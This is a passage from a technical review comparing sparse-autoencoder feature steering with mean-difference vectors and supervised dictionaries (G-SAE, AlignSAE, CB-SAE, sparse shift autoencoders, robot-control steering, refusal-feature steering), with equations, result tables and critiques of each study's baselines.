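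The poor results for a fixed set of features suggest that adapting to the input matters, but perhaps not mainly because the prompt changes which features are chosen. For the larger Gemma, all the features that the method suppressed in the first turn of MT-Bench came from the same list of 50, so the choice varied only within a narrow range. More of the benefit may come from leaving inactive features alone. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that amplifying preferred features without suppressing others gave worse results on both Gemma models.

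As in FSRL, few of the important features concerned safety or particular topics. Of the 50 features most often suppressed in the larger Gemma, GPT-5-mini classified 34 as managing the conversation, for example by asking for clarification or introducing a polite phrase. It put only 15 of 50 random features in this category. Unlike FSRL, the method made little use of formatting features.

### Optimising attention queries for each answer

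Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, provide a second comparison between sparse and dense optimisation, in a different part of the model. They steer attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token draws information from. The model first writes an ordinary answer. The method encodes its queries, adjusts the resulting code by gradient descent, and decodes the result. With class centres $c_k$ for the possible attributes, it maximises

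$$\log P(T \mid z) = \log \frac{\exp(-\lVert z-c_T\rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2)},$$

which is highest when the code is much closer to the target centre $c_T$ than to the others. The gradient is

$$\nabla_z \log P(T \mid z) = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P(k \mid z)\, c_k\Big).$$

Every step is therefore a mixture of differences between class centres. Linear decoding turns this into a mixture of mean-difference vectors without their reconstruction-error terms. The input affects the proportions of the mixture and how far the method moves the code, since the method stops once the code is close enough to the target.

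This explains why the dense version, which runs the same optimisation on the queries themselves, performs so similarly. In one test, three models had to find a short, safe or long path through a grid described in text. The sparse version succeeded more often in all nine combinations of model and goal, but by only 0.7 percentage points on average. With about 3,000 test grids, most of these differences could be due to chance. The sparse version's rate of invalid paths, such as ones that cross a wall, was also 3.7 points lower, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. A fixed sparse vector succeeded 1.1 points less often than the optimised one, so adapting to each answer helped slightly more than using the dictionary did.

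The dictionary made a larger difference when Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered feedback on programming exercises towards six levels of cognitive complexity. The sparse version hit the intended level in 25.4 percent of cases with GPT-4o as the judge and 27.1 percent with Claude, compared with 21.1 and 21.3 percent for the dense version. A plain mean-difference vector in the residual stream came closer to the sparse version, at 22.2 and 25.0 percent. On TruthfulQA, they tested only the dense version, so its benefits there did not come from sparse features. It gave more truthful and informative answers than three kinds of fixed vector and changed the model's next-token probabilities much less.

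To isolate the effect of sparsity, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained a second set of autoencoders with a penalty on the squares of the feature activations, which makes them small but not sparse. Both types reached the target about equally well. With the sparse autoencoders, the distances to the other class centres changed less, in some cases by a factor of almost five. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity itself makes an intervention more selective, but it concerns distances inside the autoencoder, not the text. The objective also rewards moving away from the other centres, so this movement isn't necessarily an unwanted side effect.

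## What happens when labels are used to train the dictionary itself?

Most of the methods so far start from a finished dictionary, but a supervised dictionary uses labels during training. A few reserved features are trained to signal chosen concepts, while the others are left to reconstruct activations. The reserved features detect their concepts well and usually steer better than the features of an ordinary dictionary. It is much less clear whether they steer better than a mean-difference vector or a probe trained on the same labels, because hardly any study has compared them on equal terms.

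### From one reserved feature to many

The approach goes back to November 2024, when Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, added a classification loss to a sparse autoencoder. One feature has to signal whether a text is toxic. If $a_1$ is the encoder's response for that feature and $y$ is the label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} + \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(a_1),\, y\big),$$

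where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. Only the second term uses labels, and it applies to a single feature. Härle and colleagues compared the result with an autoencoder trained without the second term and with the unsteered model, but not with a probe or a mean-difference vector from the same labels. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* extends the method to several concepts and reports reducing toxicity while making the text more Shakespearean.

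In 2025, the SCAR team generalised the idea as the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE). Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve the first $c$ features for $c$ concepts and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[\,y_i\log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\,\big].$$

They trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on the base version of Llama 3 8B, using three labelled datasets. One contains toxic and harmless snippets, another pairs lines from Shakespeare with modern paraphrases, and the third labels 24 kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers and addresses, word by word. Where only whole texts had labels, they gave each token the label of its text. Up to 2,048 features can be active on a token, far more than in public dictionaries such as Qwen-Scope's.

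To steer with concept $i$, they add its decoder direction, scaled to the length of the current activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,d_i .$$

For toxicity, $\alpha$ is −0.4, so the added vector is 40 percent as long as the activation and points away from the concept. The dictionary runs while the model generates text only when several concepts are steered at once. The reserved features' activations then determine how strongly to push on each concept.

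### What the labels teach the decoder

The classification loss acts on the encoder. On its own, it trains the reserved feature as a linear probe, specifically a logistic regression on the activation. The decoder direction, which is used for steering, is not directly supervised by the labels and is trained only to help with reconstruction.

A short calculation shows what kind of direction this produces. Suppose the reserved feature has learned its label perfectly, so that $z_i = y$, and let $r$ be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. Apart from the division by $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which only changes how much each example counts, the best decoder direction is

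$$d_i = \mathbb{E}[r \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y=0] = v_{\text{MD}} - \sum_{f\neq i}\Delta_f\, d_f ,$$

where $\Delta_f$ is again the difference in feature $f$'s average activation between the two sets. The guided direction is therefore the mean-difference vector minus whatever the other features already account for.

This could help or hurt. If the toxic examples often mention politics and the dictionary has features for politics, those features absorb the confound, leaving less of it in the guided direction. But if other features respond to insults and swear words, they also take some of the toxicity out of the guided direction. G-SAE's loss does not favour the first outcome over the second. The calculation also shows that the most important baseline is a mean-difference vector computed from the same examples.

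### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle and colleagues also introduced a measure of how completely a single feature captures a concept. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) works as follows:

1. Encode labelled examples and train a decision tree to predict the label from the feature activations. The feature at the root of the tree is the most informative one. Call its accuracy on its own $a_0$.
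2. Let the tree use more features and record the accuracy $A_i$ at each stage. The global score is $G = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - a_0)$, which is high when additional features contribute little.
3. Delete the root feature, train a new tree, and record the accuracy $a_1$ of the best remaining feature. The local score is $L = 2(a_0 - a_1)$, which is high when no other feature can replace the first. The factor of 2 is there because accuracy on balanced data can only fall from 1 to 0.5.
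4. Multiply the root feature's accuracy by the average of the two scores, and average over all concepts:

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{L + G}{2} .$$

For a public Llama 3 dictionary trained without labels, Härle and colleagues give an example with $a_0 = 0.75$, $L = 0.10$ and $G = 0.79$, which gives a score of about 0.33. A perfect feature scores 1. If no feature contains any information about the concept, the score is 0.25, because every accuracy is 0.5, $L$ is 0 and $G$ is 1. The ordinary dictionaries in the next table score barely above 0.25, although their best features are right about 70 percent of the time.

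The accuracies after deletion in this table follow from the published local scores.

| Concept | Ordinary: best feature | Ordinary: after deletion | Ordinary: FMS | G-SAE: best feature | G-SAE: after deletion | G-SAE: FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Privacy (24 concepts) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

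Guided dictionaries score much higher than ordinary ones, as expected, because their training loss rewards a feature for predicting the label and the score measures how well it does so. For all 26 concepts, the most informative feature was the one reserved for that concept. An ordinary dictionary needed 41 features on average to match that feature's accuracy, and more than 750 for some kinds of personal information.

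But the guided dictionary still spreads the concept across several features. With the reserved feature deleted, the best remaining feature is still slightly more accurate than the best feature of an ordinary dictionary. For toxicity, this second feature responds only to swear words. In the Shakespeare dictionary, the third-best feature responds to words such as "shall". G-SAE has in effect added a good classifier to an otherwise ordinary dictionary, and by the calculation above, the steering direction loses the parts of the concept that the other features represent.

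The ordinary dictionaries in the table are also weak examples of their kind, because they were trained on the small labelled datasets. The public Llama 3 dictionary, which was trained on 8.5 billion tokens, scored 0.42 for toxicity, higher than G-SAE. It did worse on style (0.37) and privacy (0.24).

### How well guided features steer

Härle and colleagues compared steering methods by averaging a concept score with a judge model's rating of the language. For privacy, the concept score is the percentage by which a method reduces privacy violations. PreADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's predictions under different prompts. In-context vectors (ICV) are another kind of steering vector made from labelled examples.

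| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespeare | Both at once | Fewer privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| PreADD | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| ICV | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE feature | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

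G-SAE scores highest or ties for first on every task, and a judge model also preferred its texts in direct comparisons. But the score is lenient because it is an ordinary average, which, unlike AxBench's harmonic mean, gives about half marks to fluent text that lacks the concept. On the privacy task, the unsteered model scores 0.41. Its reduction in violations is zero by definition, so that score must come entirely from a language rating of 0.82. If G-SAE kept the same rating, its score of 0.53 would mean that it removed only 24 percent of the violations.

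This is one of the few studies that compare a supervised dictionary with a mean-difference baseline, but the baseline had much less data. Härle and colleagues computed it from 120 examples for toxicity, 20 for style, 45 for the combination and 192 for privacy, which is eight per kind of personal information if they were spread evenly. They trained G-SAE for 100 passes over the datasets. The mean-difference vector trails by only 0.01 on toxicity and by 0.06 on style, where it had fewer examples. More data might close the remaining gaps, although the tie on the combined task, with 45 examples, doesn't fit that pattern neatly.

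Härle and colleagues attribute G-SAE's advantage to adjusting the steering according to how strongly each concept is present. This adjustment can't explain the results for toxicity or style alone, because they switch it off when steering a single concept. The comparison with ordinary features also has a weakness, because both kinds of dictionary used the same steering strengths, and for toxicity at least, the strength came from tests with G-SAE.

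The loss of quality depended on the model. Steering cut toxicity by 91 percent in the base Llama 3 8B and by 93 percent in the larger Gemma 2, while grammar and spelling scores fell by about 1 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, toxicity fell by 86 percent, but grammar and spelling scores fell by 12 percent.

### AlignSAE and the concept-swap test

G-SAE has no term that stops the other features from carrying the concept. AlignSAE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, introduced that December, does. It first trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder for 100 epochs without labels. A second stage of 500 epochs then assigns each concept to a reserved feature, or slot, using the loss

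$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{slots}}),\, y\big) + 0.01\,\lVert \mathrm{cov}(z_{\text{slots}}, z_{\text{free}})\rVert^2 + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction and sparsity loss. The second term uses the concept labels to train the slots as a classifier. The third needs no labels and penalises the free features for varying together with the slots. The last term has a small network predict the first token of the correct answer from the activation of the correct slot.

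Yang and colleagues tested training a dictionary with labels in an artificial setting. They finetuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The dictionary has a slot for each of these six attributes, plus 10,000 free features that are not assigned to any attribute. At layer 6, the most active slot was the correct one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91 percent of questions with new wording.

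The concept-swap test then checks whether the slots also control the answer:

1. Ask about one attribute of a person, for example the date of birth.
2. Add the decoder direction of another slot, for example the one for university, at a chosen strength.
3. Count a success only if the model names that person's actual university.

This test is strict because the model has to retrieve the right fact, not merely change the subject. At a strength of 2, 84.7 percent of swaps succeeded. The abstract gives 94.8 percent, but the detailed results and error counts support the lower figure. In three quarters of the failures, the answer was wrong but of the right type, such as a different university. The usable range was narrow, with success falling to 54 percent at a strength of 1 and 23 percent at 10.

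Yang and colleagues also removed one loss term at a time and reported each version at its best strength:

| Version | Correct slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without the classification term | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without the decorrelation term | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without the answer-prediction term | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the decorrelation term, the slots still detect most concepts but can't produce them. As in the calculation for G-SAE, this may be because free features also represent the attribute and reconstruct most of it, leaving little for the slot's decoder direction. In the last row, detection is at chance but most swaps succeed, though only at a strength of 100. So even in a dictionary trained on labels, a slot can detect a concept without being able to produce it, or produce it without detecting it. The answer-prediction term never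 worked as a predictor. Its loss stayed near 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 percent for the correct token.

Yang and colleagues included a supervised baseline only in a harder experiment, where the model has to chain two facts about 60 people and 20 relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots identified the relation perfectly at both steps, but at most 7.86 percent of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary dictionary, 1.5 to 2.7 percent succeeded, about the rate expected from guessing randomly among the 60 people. The supervised baseline, a linear probe with nearly perfect accuracy, also steered less well than AlignSAE. The comparison is fair in that both methods learned from the relation labels, but a probe is a weak baseline, because probe directions scored less than half as high as mean-difference vectors in AxBench. The easier experiment,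 where AlignSAE worked, has neither a probe nor a mean-difference baseline, although averaging the activations for each type of question would have been simple.

Yang and colleagues also extended the method to 91 relations from the knowledge base Freebase, but they tested only detection and report no swaps at this scale. The most active slot was the correct one for 98.7 percent of training questions and 75.7 percent of new ones, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing.

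### Adding concepts that a vision dictionary lacks

Supervision matters most when a dictionary has no feature for the desired concept. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a dictionary of 65,536 features for the image encoder CLIP. An automatic labelling tool matched each feature to the closest concept on a given list. On a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, 96 percent were matched to at least one feature. Coverage was 73 and 55 percent on two longer lists derived from ImageNet, the image collection they trained the dictionary on. It was 28 percent on a list of 20,000 common English words, though many of those words probably don't describe anything visible.

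Their Concept Bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE) removes the features that score worst for interpretability and steering, keeps 30,000, and adds new features for the concepts that are still missing. Three losses train the new features, while the old ones stay fixed:

- A reconstruction loss trains the encoder and decoder to make up for the removed features.
- An interpretability loss trains the encoder to match concept scores that a second CLIP model assigns to each image. These scores take the place of human labels.
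- A steering loss trains the decoder. It encodes the reconstructed activation again and compares the result with the same concept scores, so that a concept survives the trip through the decoder.

To test steering, Kulkarni and colleagues fed the edited activations to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it a blank white image, strongly activated one feature, and asked it to describe the image in one word. The score is the similarity between that word and the feature's concept.

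| Features | Steering score |
|---|---|
| All original features | 0.203 |
| Removed features | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.252 |
| New concept features | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.250 |

The complete CB-SAE steers better on average than the original dictionary, but the whole increase comes from removing poor features, and the new features slightly lower the average. As with filtering by output score, the average rises because hard cases drop out. The supervision adds coverage of concepts that the pruned dictionary couldn't express, and the new features steer better for those concepts than the average original feature. Kulkarni and colleagues compared CB-SAE only with the ordinary dictionary. A mean-difference vector between images with high and low concept scores would use the same information without an autoencoder, so we can't tell from this study whether building the concepts into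 a dictionary was worthwhile.

### Learning from differences without concept labels

Sparse Shift Autoencoders (SSAEs) need no concept labels, only pairs of texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The two phrases differ in three respects and agree in the rest. If $\delta$ is the difference between their final-layer activations, the method solves

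$$\min_{r,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta))\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_1 \le \beta .$$

The encoder $r$ and the decoder $q$ are linear apart from a constant, so the code can contain negative numbers. The constraint makes the autoencoder represent each difference with few changes. Hiramatsu and colleagues also trained a dictionary on differences, but they began with one labelled contrast and tried to break it into parts.

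Joshi and colleagues prove that their method is identifiable: with enough data, it must recover the true concept directions, except for their order and scale. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The activation is a linear function of the underlying concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
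- The observed changes span all of these concepts, and the size of each change varies continuously.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in all the others.

The last assumption can hold even if no pair changes only one concept. Suppose the concepts are language, gender and formality, and every pair changes exactly two of them. The assumption holds because pairs that keep language fixed change both gender and formality, and likewise for the other two concepts. If gender and formality always changed together, the assumption would fail, and no method could use these data to tell them apart.

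The proof has two steps. Without the sparsity constraint, any invertible mixture of the true directions reconstructs the differences perfectly, so reconstruction alone can't identify the true ones. Under the last assumption, every such mixture needs more non-zero entries on average than the true directions do, unless it only reorders or rescales them. Limiting the average number of non-zero entries to that of the true directions therefore rules out every other mixture.

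In practice, nobody knows that average or how many concepts vary. Joshi and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, and give the code as many entries as the activation has dimensions. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this version. When they made the code larger than the number of concepts, the match with the true concepts fell substantially, but steering became more accurate.

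The match is the correlation between learned features and concept labels, where 1 is perfect. The first two datasets in the table contain simple constructed word pairs, and the underlying model is the smaller Gemma 2.

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changing concept (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
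| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE outperforms even the probe on constructed data, most clearly where concepts are correlated, but the probe does better on all four realistic datasets, by a wide margin on three. Labels therefore remain valuable when they exist. The realistic pairs also involve more supervision than the method's description suggests, because Joshi and colleagues took them from existing steering benchmarks, whose makers had designed the pairs to differ in the behaviour of interest.

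There is less evidence on steering. With constructed pairs, a direction for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, transferred to words for household objects better than directions from ordinary autoencoders did. In generated text, an SSAE direction produced female pronouns at lower strengths than a Gemma Scope feature, but that may only reflect the lengths of the two vectors. Joshi and colleagues chose the SSAE direction by picking the feature that correlated best with gender labels, so they still used labels at the selection stage.

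### Reserving a place while the model itself trains

All of these methods work on a model whose activations are already fixed. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead choose a concept's direction before training and make the network adapt to it. Their networks are tiny autoencoders that compress colours into four or five numbers, with red as the concept. For an activation $\hat{z}$ of length one and a chosen direction $v$, labelled examples add the loss

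$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \hat{z}\cdot v ,$$

which is zero when the activation points along $v$. A separate term, without labels, keeps different colours from crowding together. About 83 labelled examples were enough, out of 96,064.

Projecting out the red direction after training raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime, cyan and purple intact. Deleting the weights for that dimension also destroyed cyan, which lies opposite red. When Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all colours away from the reserved dimension early in training, deletion removed red and spared cyan. These figures come from the most selective of 60 trained networks, although projection was about as selective across the other runs. Fraser and Wielopolski did not compute a red direction from the same 83 labels in a network without anchoring. Such a direction might suppress red equally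 well, but the network could also store other information there, which permanent deletion would destroy.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of this work, names transformers as the most pressing next step. In a transformer, information about a concept could bypass the anchored direction through attention to earlier tokens. The paper also addresses the worry that such training teaches a model to hide concepts. Anchoring penalises a network only for putting a concept in the wrong place, not for representing it.

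*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses concept labels to train a full language model. During special phases, training adds a concept's direction at the tokens that express the concept, just as steering would, and rewards the model for making those tokens more probable. By contrast, the losses in G-SAE and AlignSAE don't measure a direction's effect on the model's output. The steering phases improved every measure on AxBench's steering test and left general ability mostly unchanged. The baseline was the same model without those phases, so the results show that training for steering helps, but not how the resulting steering compares with using a mean-difference vector.

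### The cost of naming concepts in advance

Naming the concepts in advance also requires labelled examples of each, and the labels determine how broad each concept is. Härle and colleagues suspect that toxicity scored lowest in their study because it combines several concepts, such as profanity and hate speech, that might each need their own feature. Yang and colleagues think their method best suits fields with an agreed list of concepts, such as medicine, finance and law.

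Training on a long list of concepts can also damage the dictionary. When Härle and colleagues finetuned the public Llama 3 dictionary on one concept (either toxicity or style), the share of the model's performance that was preserved after reconstruction fell from 99 to about 98 percent. With the 24 privacy concepts, it fell to 90 percent, and the reconstruction error quadrupled. Finetuning took only a few million tokens, so adding a concept later is practical, but it requires training the dictionary again. Adding a mean-difference vector for a new concept requires computing one more average and doesn't change the existing vectors.

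Some researchers regard finding concepts that nobody listed as the best use of a dictionary, and only the free features can help with this. SSAEs do not need a list, but someone must then work out what each direction means, either by steering with it and reading the resulting text or by comparing it with labels.

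## How do the methods fare in comparisons run by other researchers?

Independent researchers have rarely tested hybrid methods, and the few comparisons have mixed results. Vectors made from dictionary features beat mean-difference vectors in most tests of robot control and arithmetic, but did much worse on a formatting task and worse at changing a model's tone. All of these tests used simple methods to select features. Other studies measured the side effects of such steering. In the worst case, amplifying a single refusal feature cut a model's score in school mathematics by more than half.

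### Arithmetic and formatting

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared a single sparse-autoencoder feature with a mean-difference vector on Gemma 2. To find the feature, Xie ran each prompt with and without an instruction or worked examples, and listed the features most active at the last token in each case. Xie then discarded the features on both lists, including several that respond to programming topics and are active whatever the prompt asks for.

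For arithmetic, Xie used the base models and four sets of word problems, including GSM8K. Xie counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output. The table shows the average accuracy across the four sets.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.8% | 60.3% |
| Mean-difference vector | 40.9% | 68.1% |
| One word added to the prompt ("If" or "First") | 41.2% | 68.1% |
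| Dictionary feature | 47.0% | 71.3% |
| One word added to the prompt ("Since" or "to") | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 54.1% | 82.1% |

The feature beat the mean-difference vector in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GSM8K on the larger model, where the mean-difference vector reached 58.7 percent and the feature 52.2 percent.

But for each vector, adding a single word to the prompt worked almost exactly as well. The smaller model's mean-difference vector made it begin its answers with "If", and adding that word to the prompt had the same effect. The feature may therefore have done better only because it produced a better opening word. Xie's way of applying the vectors makes this likely, because their strength fell from 400 or 600 to about 1 within nine tokens. Xie reduced the strength at every token because the feature produced "Since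 Since Since" at constant strength. The best scores from trying different rates of decay reappear as the main results, so Xie also seems to have tuned the rate on the test questions.

Results on formatting varied more. Xie removed the formatting instruction from prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and steered the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model instead. The mean-difference vector produced valid JSON 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 43.9 percent for the best feature. For lower-case text, the figures were 95.6 and 92.2 percent. For upper-case text, the feature succeeded 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for the vector and 70.1 percent for the written instruction. Neuronpedia describes this feature as relating to rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search for capital letters would not have found it. When the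 instruction was to include a particular word, the same features were most active with and without the instruction, so the method found no feature to steer with.

### Features against averages on twenty targets

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of activations affects a steering vector. They included a dictionary method among five ways of building a vector, but had none of their own to promote. This method collects the features that are consistently active on 16 positive prompts, tries each feature's decoder direction, and keeps the best one.

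The comparison with dictionary features that covers all five methods uses the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The target behaviours were mentioning an everyday thing such as coffee, adopting a tone or style, giving false answers, and refusing. Qwen2.5-14B judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The table gives success rates for vectors made from the last token of prompts that request the behaviour.

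| Method | Everyday things (11 targets) | Tone and style (7) | False answers (1) | Refusal (1) | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.709 | 0.934 | 0.886 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Best single feature | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.629 | 0.588 | 0.702 |

The feature does better on everyday things and refusal, and worse on tone and false answers. On the larger Gemma, SAE-TS similarly did well on London and weddings but less well on anger. The average gives the single target of false answers as much weight as the eleven everyday things combined. If all 20 targets count equally, the gap shrinks, with scores of 0.788 against 0.771.

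Ye and colleagues chose the layer and strength for every method on the test questions. They also chose the dictionary feature on those questions, which favours the feature. But their feature search used no negative examples. A plain average of the positive activations, which also ignores negatives, scored only 0.206. Much of the mean-difference vector's performance therefore comes from subtracting the negative average, and a feature search that also used negatives might have done better.

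The source of the activations affected the scores more than the choice of method did. Ye and colleagues also took activations from the answers alone, or from prompts and answers together, and either read the last token or averaged over all tokens. Depending on the source, single features scored from 0.207 to 0.702 and mean-difference vectors from 0.324 to 0.786. Mean-difference vectors scored higher for all six sources. Answers alone were usually a poor source, even though they display the behaviour most openly. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful signal is strongest just before the model produces the behaviour.

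They also cleaned vectors without a dictionary. They copied each prompt that sets up the behaviour, keeping the final question and the opening words of the answer but removing the instruction or examples. Subtracting the copy's activation removes whatever the two prompts share. On Gemma, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 0.601 with ordinary negatives to 0.863, and it also helped on Llama and Qwen. Anyone who proposes to denoise a vector with a dictionary should include this baseline, since it needs only better-matched prompts.

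### Robot control

The clearest success for a sparse vector comes from robot control. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered robot-control models, most of which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method, COAST, rescales activations along many directions at once. They compared it with a mean-difference vector between successful and failed attempts, and with a sparse version of that vector.

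To build the sparse version, they trained a small dictionary for each task on activations from about 15 attempts. They averaged the sparse codes of successes and failures separately, then dropped features that were rarely active or whose two averages differed by less than a factor of two. They decoded the remaining differences to get the steering vector. In effect, this removes weakly differing features and reconstruction errors from the mean-difference vector.

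| Benchmark and model | No steering | Mean difference | Sparse version | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
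| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The sparse version has the higher success rate in six of seven rows. On average, it adds 11 percentage points to the unsteered rate, compared with 5 for the mean difference. A simulator checks whether the robot has completed its task, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

The choice of steering strengths weakens this evidence. Miao and colleagues tried four strengths for each baseline and kept the one that did best on each task's test episodes. Both vectors had length one, but the strengths went up to 2 for the sparse version and only up to 1 for the mean difference. The mean-difference vector might have done better with stronger steering.

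Choosing the best of four strengths also inflates the results by chance. If a task had a true success rate of 50 percent and a vector had no effect, the best of four independent sets of 30 episodes would still score about nine points higher, on average, than no steering. Miao and colleagues reused the same random seeds, which probably makes this bias smaller. They report 30 episodes, but nearly all the rates for three of the four models are multiples of 1/15 or 1/16, so the number may have been about half that. The bias helps both baselines, so it casts more doubt on their gains over no steering than on the difference between them.

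### A refusal feature that damages arithmetic

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by researchers at EleutherAI and Microsoft, measured whether steering harms unrelated abilities, which none of these comparisons did. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to a high value and chose the feature that most reliably increased refusals on 250 prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuard.

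The table compares the effect of clamping this feature to 10 or 12 with that of a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. The attacks are conversations that work towards a harmful request over several turns.

| Measure | No steering | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
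| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with a feature found with one prompt made the model much safer across many kinds of harm. But at the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of harmless prompts, and its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The prompt was slightly better against multi-turn attacks and barely lowered scores on the three ability tests.

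The team found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every area of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model became much more likely to choose option C. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Its refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1 percent.

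The drop in benchmark scores probably comes from how the refusal feature is amplified, not from any special link between refusal and arithmetic. As a control, the researchers amplified an unrelated feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, and this could reduce the scores even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In the paper's abstract, the researchers suggest instead that refusal may be deeply entangled with general ability.

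The researchers added the reconstruction error back, so the intervention directly changed each activation along only one decoder direction. But they intervened at every token, including those of arithmetic problems, where a refusal feature would normally be inactive. Later layers then received combinations that rarely or never occurred in training. The results contradict the claim that amplifying a feature affects only its own concept, but they don't show that the feature represents several concepts. A feature can respond to one concept and still disrupt others when a researcher forces it on.

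These results also do not show that dictionary features do more damage than other vectors, because the study has no mean-difference baseline. The study does include attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on the safety prompt. That method also lowered MMLU to 56.3 percent and GSM8K to 69.1 percent, and the model refused 56.4 percent of harmless WildGuard prompts.

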